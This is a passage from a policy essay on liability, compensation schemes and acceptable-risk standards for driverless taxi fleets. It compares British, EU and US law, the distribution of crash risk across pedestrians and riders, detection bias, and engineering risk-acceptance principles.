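If the company bears the full harm, it takes every precaution except the lower speed and has 10 crashes a year. If it bears half, it also skips the sensors and has 20. If it bears a quarter, it buys only the software and has 30. A regulator could get the same result as full liability by setting a limit of 10, but it would first have to find out what each precaution costs, which the company knows better. The human baseline of 200 doesn't affect this calculation.

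This works most simply under *strict liability*, where the company pays whether or not it was careless. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it failed to take a precaution that a reasonable company would have taken. If courts judged precautions perfectly, the company would still buy the first three precautions, but the victims of the remaining ten crashes would get nothing. Courts would also need the same information as the regulator, because they would have to work out what each precaution was worth.

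### Why companies often pay less than the full harm

Several things reduce the share of the harm that a company bears:

- Some victims can't prove that the machine caused their injuries, especially when the evidence is in the company's own records.
- Some accept a settlement well below the harm because they need the money soon, or because the law limits what a court can award.
- The company may go bankrupt before it has paid.
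- Nobody claims for some harms, such as the hour that each driver loses behind a stalled taxi.

Several modest shortfalls in compensation can add up to a large one. If half of the victims make a claim, three quarters of those can prove their case, and they settle for two thirds of the harm on average, the company pays for only a quarter of the harm. Courts could make up for this by ordering companies that lose to pay more than the harm. In this example, three victims in eight succeed, so each would have to receive about $2.7 million for a $1 million injury. American courts award *punitive damages* on top of compensation, but generally only for conduct much worse than ordinary carelessness, so these don't routinely cover the shortfall.

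Bankruptcy matters most for rare disasters. If a fleet has a one-in-fifty chance each year of causing 500 serious crashes in a day, and each crash does $1 million of harm, the expected harm is $10 million a year. A company worth $100 million can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is only $2 million a year. It would turn down a safeguard that cost $5 million a year and removed the risk. The city could require $500 million of insurance, which would give the insurer a reason to demand the safeguard. But the insurer would have to guess at the chance of such a disaster, as the city does, so the city should still limit how many cars one fault can affect.

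### What existing arrangements cover

Legislators have tried several ways of deciding who pays.

| Arrangement | Who pays the victim | What the victim must prove | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| British insurer-pays rule | The car's insurer | That the car caused the accident while driving itself | Damage to the car and to goods it carries for hire |
| EU Product Liability Directive | The manufacturer, or sometimes an importer or seller | A defect, damage and a link between them, with help from presumptions | Purely financial losses, and usually defects that nobody could have discovered |
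| Withdrawn EU AI liability proposal | Whoever was at fault | Fault, and that the AI system gave rise to the damage | Harm that was nobody's fault |
| American product liability | The manufacturer or seller | Usually a defect that caused the injury | Crashes without a provable defect |
| California's police notices | Nobody | Nothing, since an officer records the violation | All the victim's losses |
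| American vaccine-injury scheme | A fund financed by a tax on vaccines | A listed injury within a set time, or that the vaccine caused the injury | Pain and suffering above a fixed sum |
| New Zealand's accident scheme | A public fund | That an accident caused the injury | Part of lost earnings, and most pain and suffering |

### Britain's insurers and licensed companies

Britain's *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* comes closest to paying victims for every crash. If an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays for deaths, injuries and most property damage. The victim doesn't have to show that anything was wrong with the car, though she gets less if she was partly to blame. If the owner tampered with the software or skipped an update he should have known was vital to safety, the insurer still has to pay a pedestrian, but it may be able to recover the money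 from the owner.

The insurer can also recover its money from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim. This matters for deterrence because the company that wrote the software bears the cost only if the insurer can prove a case against it. That may be difficult under Britain's current product liability law, which dates from 1987 and focuses on damage caused by tangible products. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, proposes in its consultation *Product liability* to extend the law to software and AI systems, and to let courts presume a defect when evidence is exceptionally difficult to get. The consultation runs until January 14, 2027, and the commission expects to publish its final report late that year.

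The weakness matters little if one company builds, owns and insures its robotaxis, because a bad record will raise its premiums. But the law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Popular Science that in future one company could develop the driving system, another install it in vehicles and others buy them. If a buyer's insurer can't recover its payouts from the developer, the buyers pay for the developer's mistakes through their premiums.

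The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates the role of *authorised self-driving entity*, a company responsible for how each authorised vehicle drives. The person who would otherwise be the driver is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself. According to CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, if a company breaks its regulatory duties, the government can issue a "redress notice" for loss or damage to road users, or for "inconvenience" or "annoyance". These notices could cover some harms nobody would sue over, such as delays behind a stalled taxi, but only when the company has broken its duties.

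Parliament did not treat liability as a substitute for an error standard. The government must write safety principles that aim to make authorised automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, a stricter baseline than the average driver.

### Europe's rules on defective products

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and explicitly counts software as a product. It applies to products that companies first sell or put into service after December 8, 2026. It also covers companies that develop robotaxis and run them instead of selling them, because anyone who develops a product for their own use counts as a manufacturer.

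National governments had until December 9, 2026, to write the directive into national law, and some started late. Germany published its law on October 27, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). German courts will be able to demand evidence from suppliers and safety authorities as well as from the company being sued. Spain was still at an early stage in late October, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported on December 4 that Ireland had not yet published a draft.

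A victim still has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect after an "obvious malfunction" in ordinary use, which might cover a taxi that drives into a flooded creek. If the technology is so complicated that proof is excessively difficult, she only has to show that a defect or causal link is likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

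Even so, a company doesn't have to pay for every crash. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks "the safety that a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. Suppose a driverless taxi hits a cyclist after misjudging her turn, in a situation where a good human driver would also have hit her. Before awarding compensation, a court has to decide whether people are entitled to expect a taxi to drive better than a good human driver. The directive therefore still requires an error standard, which it largely leaves to judges to set.

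The company can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A pedestrian hit by a driverless taxi because of such a defect has no one to blame and, under this directive, no claim against the manufacturer, though her country's motor insurance rules may still protect her. Governments can remove this defence for particular kinds of product if they can justify doing so in the public interest. A government worried about responsibility gaps has a strong reason to do this for driverless cars.

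The defence is less useful to a company that can still update its cars. The directive treats such cars as remaining within the manufacturer's control, and the test then also covers what could be known during that time. The company also can't avoid liability because a faulty update came after the sale. Its liability isn't reduced when a hacker exploits the defect, so it has a reason to pay for security.

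Financial losses are the directive's biggest omission. It covers death, injury (including medically recognized psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), a French article about AI agents, points out that it doesn't cover money that an agent loses, and that JPMorgan makes its customers bear such losses. The directive also wouldn't compensate the qualified job applicants whom every employer rejects because of the same software.

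The European Commission had proposed a separate law that might have helped victims. According to EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)496*, it would have applied to fault-based claims and let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. It would also have let courts presume that a company's fault influenced what its AI system did, but the victim would still have had to prove the fault and show that the system gave rise to the damage. According to Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025), the Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement" among member states. It withdrew the proposal that October.

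In October 2026, socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules, and Arba Kokalari, a leading centre-right member, replied that the EU's AI Act was enough (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The AI Act mostly regulates what companies do before and while they sell a system, so it doesn't by itself compensate anyone. Italy has gone ahead alone with a decree, in force since September 30, 2026, that provides for disclosure of evidence, a presumption of causation and claims made directly against the company's insurer (Mondaq, *Italy's Evolving AI Framework*).

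### American lawsuits and California's notices

Product liability in the United States is mostly state law, and many states treat a design as defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced the risk at an acceptable cost. This is the same calculation as in deterrence, but a jury makes it after the crash. A victim of a driverless car may need expensive experts to show that better software was possible, and someone with only a broken wrist is unlikely to find a lawyer who will pay for those experts. People with minor injuries can therefore go uncompensated even when the company is clearly at fault.

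Gregory Keating, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Popular Science that driverless cars that break the law should be treated "like any other licensed driver". If courts applied the same idea to injuries, a victim could win by showing that the car drove worse than a reasonable person would have, for example by running a red light, without anyone having to find the fault in the code. This simpler rule would hold machines and people to the same standard.

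Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue notices of noncompliance for violations by autonomous vehicles, even if no one is hurt. The company must send each notice to the Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the driving put people in danger, according to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026). A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

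Matthew Raifman of the University of California, Berkeley, compares this system to pollution permits for power plants, which a regulator can suspend after repeated violations. Suspension can be a much larger threat than any fine. In November 2026, the department barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways for entering closed lanes, although nobody had been hurt and there was no one to compensate. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) explains that the new rules also let the department restrict a fleet's size, speed or territory, and require companies to report their mileage. Officials can use the mileage to calculate each company's notices per mile, which the Austin citation counts did not allow.

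### Schemes that pay without asking who was at fault

Since 1974, New Zealand has paid for accidental injuries from a public fund and barred most lawsuits for compensation. Someone hit by a driverless taxi there could be compensated without knowing whether the software, the road or another driver was responsible. The United States set up a narrower scheme for childhood vaccines in 1986. A family whose child suffers a listed reaction soon after a vaccination can collect from a fund without proving that the vaccine was defective, but must apply to the fund before suing the manufacturer.

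Both schemes are good at compensation but weak at deterrence. The vaccine tax depends on the number of doses and the diseases they prevent, not on the manufacturer's safety record. Suppose ten driverless taxi companies of equal size paid into a shared fund that just covered the cost of their crashes. A company that spent $300,000 to prevent a $1 million crash would save only $100,000, because the other nine would share the benefit. It would not spend the money unless its payments depended on its own crashes.

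According to Legal 500's *Cross-border Class Actions, Collective Redress, And The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026), state health bodies in Denmark, Iceland and France pay consumers' claims and then seek the money from manufacturers. The victim gets paid without a long lawsuit, and an agency with its own lawyers and many similar cases is better placed than she is to prove the defect. The EU's Product Liability Directive allows but does not require governments to set up compensation schemes for cases where the liable company is bankrupt or no one is liable.

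### Explanation and condemnation

Making payment easier can leave the victim knowing less. A British insurer has to pay regardless of what went wrong inside the car, so the pedestrian can be fully compensated without learning why it hit her. In the EU she can ask a court to order disclosure of evidence, but only after she has sued, and a company that wants to keep its records private can settle first. Compensation schemes therefore don't replace a duty to publish the cause of every serious crash. Britain could easily add such a duty to its scheme, because an insurer that hopes to recover its money from the software company already has to investigate.

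Paying is not the same as being condemned, since people pay insurance premiums without having done anything wrong. But the law can still condemn what individuals at the company do. The UK Parliament's notes on the bill that became the 2024 Act list an offence of giving false safety information or withholding safety information, and an aggravated offence when someone dies or is seriously injured. Engineers deserve blame for hiding a known fault but not for missing an undetectable one. Some crashes will therefore leave nobody to condemn, as already happens with some crashes involving human drivers.

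### What remains of the case for a stricter standard

If the company pays for the full harm, it already has reason to take every worthwhile precaution, and its victims are compensated. The remaining problems are the lack of a culprit and any failure to explain the crash. Under the earlier formula, which counts any careless driver as a culprit, the limit would be 164 serious crashes a year if the lack of a culprit made each crash a quarter worse. If payment and a proper explanation removed half of that extra harm, the limit would rise to 180. That is still a margin of 10 percent, but it depends on a guess about how much victims mind the lack of a culprit. Any fleet as safe as Waymo's would easily meet the limit.

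Partial liability gives a stronger reason for a limit. In the earlier example, a company that bears a quarter of the harm stops reducing crashes at 30, when 10 would be better for everyone taken together. A limit of 10 would correct this. But that number comes from the cost of the company's precautions, and it would be 10 whether human drivers had 200 crashes or 20. The argument also applies to human drivers, who rarely bear the full cost of their crashes, which is one reason cities have speed limits. Making the company bear more of the harm would often be simpler than setting a limit, for example by requiring more insurance or charging a fee for each hour that a stalled taxi blocks a street.

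Victims are also worse off if nobody compensates them. Suppose that an uncompensated crash does 50 percent more harm than a compensated one, because the victim also loses her savings or her home. If 40 percent of the people whom human drivers injure go uncompensated, the human drivers' 200 crashes do as much harm as 240 compensated ones. A fleet that never compensated anyone would do the same harm with 160 crashes. This is a sound argument for requiring such a fleet to have 20 percent fewer crashes than human drivers, but making the company pay would be better, since it would also help the victims of the 160 crashes.

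### When liability keeps out a safer machine

Making a fleet pay for all the harm it causes can also lead to more injuries if human drivers pay for only part of theirs. Human drivers in the example city cause 200 serious crashes per billion miles, which at $1 million each comes to 20 cents a mile. If they and their insurers pay for only a quarter of this, they pay 5 cents a mile. A fleet that has half as many crashes causes 10 cents of harm a mile, and if it is liable for all of it, it pays twice as much as the human drivers. If its other costs are about the same as theirs, it will lose customers to them, and more people will get hurt.

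In this example, full liability works like an unstated safety margin of 75 percent, because the fleet pays less in damages than human drivers only if it has fewer than 50 crashes per billion miles. This would not stop Waymo, which by its own figures has about 10 crashes per billion miles and would pay about a cent a mile, but it would matter for a new company whose cars were only somewhat safer than human drivers.

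The assumption that human drivers pay a quarter is invented but plausible. Texas requires drivers to carry only $30,000 of insurance for each person they injure, and few people could pay the rest of a $1 million claim themselves. Liability has also driven companies away from a useful product before, when lawsuits led several manufacturers to stop selling childhood vaccines in the United States and Congress created the vaccine scheme in response.

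Supporters of strict rules often compare AI with ordinary goods. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green member of the European Parliament, said in the October debate, "If a phone charger explodes in your house, we never call it innovative." The comparison is fair for a product that, like a charger, only adds a new danger. But when a machine takes over a dangerous job from people, the rule has to account for the harm those people would have caused and how much of it they would have paid for.

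The best answer to this problem is to make human drivers pay more by requiring them to carry enough insurance to cover a serious injury. If that is politically impossible, the city could hold the fleet fully liable and give it a fixed rebate of 15 cents a mile, equal to the harm per mile that human drivers cause and don't pay for. The company would still save $1 million for each crash it prevented, so it would buy the $300,000 fix. Reducing its liability to a quarter would also remove the disadvantage, but the company would then save only $250,000 per crash and have no reason to buy the fix.

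## When the machine harms different people

A company that has to pay for the harm its cars do has a reason to reduce the total, but a total can fall while some people become less safe. Suppose a driverless fleet takes over all the driving in the example city, with these results:

| Serious crashes a year that injure | Human drivers | Fleet |
|---|---|---|
| People in vehicles | 140 | 90 |
| Pedestrians | 60 | 90 |
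| Anyone | 200 | 180 |

The fleet does better than parity by 20 crashes a year, but it injures half as many pedestrians again as human drivers did.

This could happen without any fault in the software. Suppose the taxis are as dangerous to pedestrians as human drivers are, at 60 serious crashes per billion miles, but drive 1.5 billion miles a year instead of 1 billion because they often travel empty between passengers. They would have 90 serious crashes with pedestrians a year instead of 60. Nobody inside an empty car can get hurt, so the extra miles add much less danger for people in vehicles. The fleet would still look 40 percent safer than human drivers, with 120 serious crashes per billion miles instead of 200. Teoh and colleagues warn that extra robotaxi traffic could reduce or reverse the benefit of having fewer people in the cars.

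### Four rules for judging the trade

A council could use any of four rules to decide whether to license this fleet:

1. Choose the lowest total.
2. Make no group worse off.
3. Raise nobody's risk in advance.
4. Give priority to people who gain nothing from the technology.

Under the lowest-total rule, the fleet is acceptable because 180 is less than 200. According to *Risk Management Core* (2023), Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving adopted a rule of this kind, called the positive risk balance.

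Under the rule against making any group worse off, the fleet is unacceptable because it leaves pedestrians worse off. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) similarly argues that society might not accept an overall improvement in safety if more cyclists died. Sparrow and Howard argue that once driverless vehicles pose less risk to third parties than human drivers do, there will be a compelling moral case against letting people drive. Their comparison also differs from one based on total harm, because it leaves out the risk that passengers take for themselves.

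Whether the fleet passes the other two rules depends on who walks and who rides. Suppose that 20,000 of the city's 100,000 residents never travel by car and suffer half of the pedestrian crashes, and that each crash injures one person. The number of these non-riders seriously hurt each year rises from 30 under human drivers (1.5 per 1,000) to 45 under the fleet (2.25 per 1,000). For the other 80,000 residents, the rate falls from about 2.1 to 1.7 per 1,000. The fleet therefore violates the rule against raising anyone's risk.

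The priority rule is more flexible. The fleet injures 15 more non-riders and 35 fewer other people. If the council counts an injury to a non-rider as twice as bad as an injury to anyone else, the extra harm counts as 30 and the benefit as 35, so the council should accept the fleet. If it counts a non-rider's injury as three times as bad, the extra harm rises to 45 and it should refuse.

Suppose instead that all residents ride the same amount and walk the same amount. Everyone's yearly risk then falls from 2.0 to 1.8 per 1,000. The fleet can still fail only the rule about groups, and only if pedestrians and passengers count as separate groups even though they are the same people at different times of day.

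| Rule | A fifth of residents never ride | Everyone rides and walks equally |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest total | Accept | Accept |
| No group worse off | Reject | Reject only if pedestrians count as a group |
| Nobody's risk raised in advance | Reject | Accept |
| Priority to people who gain nothing | Accept if their injuries count for less than about 2.3 times other people's | Accept |

Even people who sometimes ride can be worse off. The fleet cuts the risk of riding by about 36 percent and raises the risk of walking by 50 percent, so a resident's total risk rises if more than about 42 percent of her present risk comes from walking. Someone who walks to work every day and takes a taxi once a month is in much the same position as someone who never rides.

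The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson distinguishes the people a risk threatens from those who benefit from it and those who decide on it. *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management* (Goodall, 2016) quotes seven questions that Hansson would ask about any risk. They include whether the people exposed to it benefit, how much say they had in the decision, and whether the decision-maker benefits from other people's exposure. The non-riders bear the risk, while passengers get the benefit and the company chooses the software and earns the fares. Hansson has also argued that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of an equitable system of risk-taking that works to her advantage.

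But human driving may not meet that condition either. Non-riders already suffer 30 serious crashes a year from other people's cars, and get little in return beyond buses, deliveries and ambulances. A council that gives non-riders priority therefore has a reason to lower speed limits for human drivers as well as restrict the fleet.

### New victims without a new risk

Changing the driver changes which people get hurt, even if it raises nobody's risk. Suppose again that all residents walk and ride equally, and that the people the fleet injures are no more likely than anyone else to be among those human drivers would have injured. On average, only 0.36 people a year (180 × 200 / 100,000) would be injured in both cases, so nearly all of the fleet's 180 victims would have escaped injury if people had still been driving.

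On most views, people who are harmed only because the fleet was licensed have no complaint against the decision to license it. The decision lowered each person's risk, and nobody could have known who would be unlucky. Johann Frick defended a view of this kind in 2015, arguing that we should justify a risky policy to each person by her prospects before anyone knows the outcome. A rule against creating new victims would also forbid almost any change to the roads. Moving a bus stop to a safer corner, for example, changes who is crossing the street when a careless driver comes past.

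Some philosophers disagree. Sophia Reibetanz argued in 1998 that if we know a policy will harm somebody, we should give that person's complaint full weight, even though we don't yet know who it will be. On this view, the fleet's victims do have a complaint. But the people whom human drivers would have injured each have an equally strong complaint against keeping human drivers, and there are 200 of them. To justify a stricter standard for the fleet, one would also have to claim that the city does harm by licensing machines but only allows harm by keeping human drivers. That is hard to defend, because the city licenses the human drivers too.

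One crash shows how the two kinds of complaint differ. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo struck a girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that she had got out of a car waiting in a queue and crossed in front of it into the taxi's path, and that her injuries were minor. Waymo said that its car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before it hit her, and that its model of a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. If the model is right, she was better off with the Waymo than with an attentive person driving in its place. But if no Waymo had been running that morning, there might have been no car there at that moment. That would be true of almost any crash, and it isn't a reason to blame the company. A better complaint would be that the car should have gone more slowly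 near a school at drop-off time, because that would have exposed every child there to less risk. Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* that the NHTSA investigation covers how the cars are meant to behave in school zones.

### Software that moves risk from one person to another

Driving software can shift risk between groups through decisions that seem trivial. Goodall describes a patent for a car that adjusts its position within its lane. If it has a large truck on its left and a small car on its right, it can reduce the expected harm by moving closer to the small car. Over millions of miles, drivers of small cars would have slightly more crashes and truck drivers slightly fewer. Goodall writes that this "transfers risk from one party to another, without anyone's consent".

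People also edge away from trucks, but each does it in their own way, while a fleet does it the same way every time. Minimizing total harm in every maneuver can have perverse results. Goodall imagines a car that has to hit one of two motorcyclists, only one of whom is wearing a helmet. A car programmed to minimize harm would always hit the one with the helmet, and so penalize the safer rider. A car that keeps a longer distance behind heavy vehicles, because hitting them is worse, may crash more often with small, cheap cars, whose owners are often poorer.

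Engineers can also program a car to protect other people by putting its own passengers at more risk. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) compared a "selfish" planner, which accounts only for the car's own risk, with one designed to distribute risk fairly. In simulation, the fair planner reduced the risk to pedestrians and cyclists by more than it increased the risk to the car's passengers. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) also tested an "altruistic" planner, which had the highest total risk because it put so much on the car itself. So a planner can better protect people outside the car without raising total risk, but shifting too much risk to the car raises the total.

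These simulations show that a design decision can cause a shift like the one in the example city, and the council could ask the company to disclose and change such a decision. The simulations use estimated risks and don't show what any company's software does.

### Waymo's record by type of victim

Waymo compares its injury crashes with the number that human drivers would have had over the same 271 million miles to June 2026. These are some of the types it lists:

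| Crash with at least one injury | Human drivers (expected) | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| One vehicle alone | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Front of one vehicle into the rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |

This is almost the reverse of the example city. Injury crashes of all types fell by 82 percent, so pedestrians gained more than the average road user. Chance alone can't explain the pedestrian figure, because the 95 percent interval around seven crashes reaches only about 14. Extra miles are unlikely to cancel the gain, because at these rates Waymo's cars would have to drive about 13 times as far as the human drivers they replaced before they injured as many pedestrians.

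Front-to-rear crashes make up about half of Waymo's injury crashes but only a sixth of the human ones, though the number of such crashes fell. A group's share of the crashes can grow while its risk falls, so a change in the mix is not in itself a reason for anybody to object. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, compares only the mix, so the study can include companies that don't publish their mileage. Turns across another vehicle's path and single-vehicle crashes make up a smaller share of driverless crashes than of human ones. Jang points out that this comparison can't tell us whether driverless cars crash more or less often.

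Most front-to-rear crashes involving driverless cars seem to happen when another vehicle hits the driverless car from behind. In the more serious ones, Jang found that the driverless car was in front about eight times as often as it was behind, whereas human drivers were in each position equally often. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91 percent less often than human drivers did, but that other vehicles ran into them only 40 percent less often, though chance could just about explain the difference. People who drive behind robotaxis, and passengers inside them, may therefore gain less than pedestrians do. Federal crash reports give only the worst injury in each crash, so we can't tell whether it was the people in the vehicle behind or the robotaxi's passengers who were hurt.

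Empty cars also affect who gets hurt. Jang found that about half of driverless crashes happened with no passenger aboard, and that this accounts for about 42 percent of the apparent gap in injuries between driverless and human crashes. This makes driverless cars look safer in crashes between vehicles, but it can't explain why so few pedestrians got hurt, because an empty car hits a pedestrian as hard as a full one.

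The choice of baseline matters more for pedestrians and cyclists than for the total. Teoh and colleagues' figures for whole urban areas imply that human drivers would have had about 23 reported crashes with pedestrians over Waymo's 271 million miles, compared with Waymo's estimate of 93, and about 14 with cyclists, compared with 65. Waymo's figures are higher partly because it weights by neighbourhood and partly because it adds an estimate of crashes that nobody reported to the police. Both adjustments are reasonable, so Teoh and colleagues' baseline is probably too low. Even so, seven pedestrian crashes would be well below it. The evidence for cyclists is weaker, because a fleet no safer than human drivers would have nine or fewer crashes about one time in eight when 14 were expected.

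Teoh and colleagues' comparison found only three Waymo crashes with cyclists. The resulting crash rate was 19 percent above the human rate, but the true rate could be anywhere from about 60 percent below the human rate to nearly four times as high. A council that looked only at the study's clear overall result would miss this uncertainty about cyclists.

### Whether cameras miss some people more often

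Waymo doesn't break down its pedestrian crashes by age or skin color, and seven crashes would be too few to show much. In *Bias Behind the Wheel*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2023) instead tested eight pedestrian-detection programs on 8,311 street photographs in which they had labelled the people. On average, the share of children the programs missed was 20 percent higher than the share of adults. The gaps were much smaller between women and men (1.19 percent) and between people with dark and light skin (0.44 percent), but at night the programs missed significantly more women than men.

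The result for skin color is less reassuring than it looks because it comes from 3,513 labels in a single American collection. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study found detectors were 2.8 percent less precise for people with darker skin in low light. An average over day and night could hide a gap that appears only in low light.

Khoshkdahan and colleagues tested eight detectors, including versions of the newer YOLOv12, on about 195,000 pedestrians in 31 European cities. The detectors were more likely to miss people seen from the side, who are often crossing the road, and people whose lower legs were hidden. These misses are dangerous but hardly unfair, since everybody crosses the road. By contrast, a gap by age or skin color puts the extra risk on the same people every day, because childhood lasts for years and skin color doesn't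 change.

Greater accuracy may also narrow the gaps between groups. Cascade R-CNN missed the fewest people overall and had the smallest differences between groups. At a medium confidence setting, it missed about 8 percent of pedestrians, while two other detectors missed about 44 percent.

These studies used single photographs and publicly available detectors. A robotaxi gets many views of the same person as it approaches, and Waymo's cars also use laser sensors and radar, which don't depend on skin color or daylight the way a camera does. Waymo said its car in Santa Monica detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge from behind the stopped vehicle. The studies are a reason to test each company's complete system, but they don't prove that it fails. Machines should be compared with human drivers, who treat pedestrians unequally too. Tara Goddard and colleagues found in 2015 that Black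 pedestrians at a crossing in Portland, Oregon, waited about a third longer than white ones for a driver to stop.

### Whether to lower the total or set separate limits

If the council wants the fleet to injure no more pedestrians than human drivers do, it could limit pedestrian crashes to 60. The fleet's total could then be as high as 150, because 90 of its 180 crashes injure people in vehicles. Lowering the overall limit to 120 would also bring pedestrian crashes down to 60 if the company reduced both kinds equally, but the company could instead cut the crashes that injure people in vehicles from 90 to 30 and leave all 90 pedestrian crashes. The possible shift in harm toward pedestrians therefore supports a separate limit for them but gives no good reason to lower the total.

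A separate limit can still do harm if the company can't meet it. Refusing the fleet would prevent 30 pedestrian injuries a year but leave 50 more people in vehicles injured. Lundgren, Hansson and Belin (2021), in *Self-Driving Vehicles*, warn that a low tolerance for driverless accidents may delay systems that would substantially reduce risk. Each additional group with its own limit is another possible reason for delay.

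Before refusing the fleet, the council should try to pass some of the gains to the people who lose. Hansson asks whether redistribution or compensation could change how fair a risk is. Suppose safer crossings prevent one serious pedestrian crash a year for every $200,000 spent annually. The company could prevent 30 a year for $6 million a year, or less than half a cent for each of its 1.5 billion miles. The total would fall to 150. If the crossings helped non-riders as much as other pedestrians, the fleet would pass all four rules.

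The council also has to decide which groups count, because anyone who divides a population finely enough will find some group that does worse. Rules against discrimination in automated decisions, such as hiring, address this problem by listing protected characteristics, including race, sex and age. In road safety, a group has a stronger claim to its own limit if its members can't easily leave it and gain little from the technology. Non-riders and children meet both conditions better than people who drive behind robotaxis.

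Small groups also require far more evidence. It would take 15 million crash-free miles to show that a fleet is no worse than human drivers overall, 50 million to show it for pedestrians, and 500 million for a group that human drivers injure six times per billion miles. If the council instead assumes that every group is safe until the data show otherwise, and tests 20 groups with a 5 percent chance of error for each, it should expect about one false alarm per review from a fleet that treats everyone equally well.

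The council can set a limit and count crashes for pedestrians as a whole. For children, or for people with dark skin at night, it would do better to test the cars on a closed road with dummies of different sizes and skin tones, in daylight and in the dark, and require similar stopping distances for every dummy.

Children at bus stops need yet another rule. Blad reports that Atlanta's schools recorded nine cases of Waymos illegally passing buses between May 2025 and January 2026, and that the district told its bus drivers to take extra care around Waymos near stops. A limit on injuries at bus stops would take years to check, and a child would have to get hurt before it had any effect. The cameras on the buses can enforce a ban on passing them from the first day.

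## How engineers decide that a risk is acceptable

Airlines, railways and nuclear power companies used machines that could kill people long before self-driving cars existed, so their engineers had to decide how often such a machine may fail. Sirgabsou, Hardin and colleagues (2026), in *A revised framework for the assessment of psychological safety in autonomous vehicles*, give the usual engineering definition of safety, "freedom from unacceptable risks", where a risk combines the severity of an event with its likelihood. To decide which risks are unacceptable, engineers use a *risk acceptance principle*, a rule for judging when the remaining risk is low enough. Engineers use several such principles, which give very different answers for the same fleet of driverless taxis.

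### Machines and the people who operate them

Engineers usually set a much stricter limit for a machine than anyone sets for the person operating it. An airliner's designers must show that any system failure that would normally destroy the aircraft is "extremely improbable", which regulators' guidance takes to mean less than once in a billion flight hours. Nobody sets such a number for pilots, although their mistakes contribute to far more accidents than faulty equipment does. Railway engineers design signalling so that a dangerous failure happens less than once in 100 million hours. Trains in Britain pass a few hundred red signals without permission each year, mostly because of drivers' mistakes.

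Ordinary cars are also held to a stricter standard than their drivers. Britain's Department for Transport reports in *Automated vehicles* (2026) that human error contributed to 88 percent of the collisions recorded in Great Britain in 2020. A manufacturer whose brakes contributed to even 1 percent of those collisions would face a recall.

The stricter treatment of driverless cars may have little to do with AI. People may expect more of products than of other people, and a driving system is a product that does a person's job. American law has not settled how to classify it, because the federal government sets standards for vehicles and the states license drivers.

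### The principles applied to the example city

French railway engineers use a principle called GAMAB (*globalement au moins aussi bon*, "overall at least as good"), which requires a new transport system to be at least as safe overall as an equivalent existing one. Human drivers in the example city have 12 fatal crashes a year, each killing one person, so a fleet that did all the driving could kill at most 12 people a year. The principle gets stricter as machines improve. Once a fleet with 10 serious crashes a year is running, it becomes the existing system, and the city would reject a new fleet with 100, even if that fleet would replace human drivers who have 200.

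The positive risk balance, which Germany's ethics commission adopted in 2017, still compares automated driving with human driving. The commission added that if automated driving does less harm overall, unavoidable remaining risks are no reason to keep it off the road. In the example city, 11 deaths a year would meet this standard.

The German principle of *minimum endogenous mortality* bases its limit on the lowest natural death rate of any age group rather than on the existing system. That group is older children, whose rate engineers put at about 2 in 10,000 a year. A new technology should not add noticeably to this rate. Since a person may be exposed to about 20 technologies at once, each is allowed a twentieth of it, or 1 in 100,000 a year. In a city of 100,000, the fleet could therefore cause one death a year, a limit twelve times as strict as the human baseline. The limit for serious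 injuries is ten times higher, or 10 a year. By Waymo's own figures, its fleet would have about 10 serious crashes a year in the example city, and if deaths fell in proportion, it would kill 0.6 people a year. It would therefore come close to meeting even this standard. An odd effect of tying the limit to children's death rate is that better medicine for children would tighten the limit on taxis.

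Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), uses two fixed limits, which it first set out for nuclear power stations. It regards a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 a year as intolerable for members of the public, and a risk below 1 in a million a year as broadly acceptable. In the example city, these limits equal 10 deaths a year and 0.1 deaths a year. Human drivers, with 12 deaths a year, would exceed the upper limit, although the HSE does not apply it to road traffic.

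These limits apply to each person, so a citywide average can hide a violation. Suppose the fleet killed 10 people a year, and five of them were among the 20,000 residents who never travel by car. Those residents would face a risk of 1 in 4,000, well over the limit, even though the citywide average would be 1 in 10,000.

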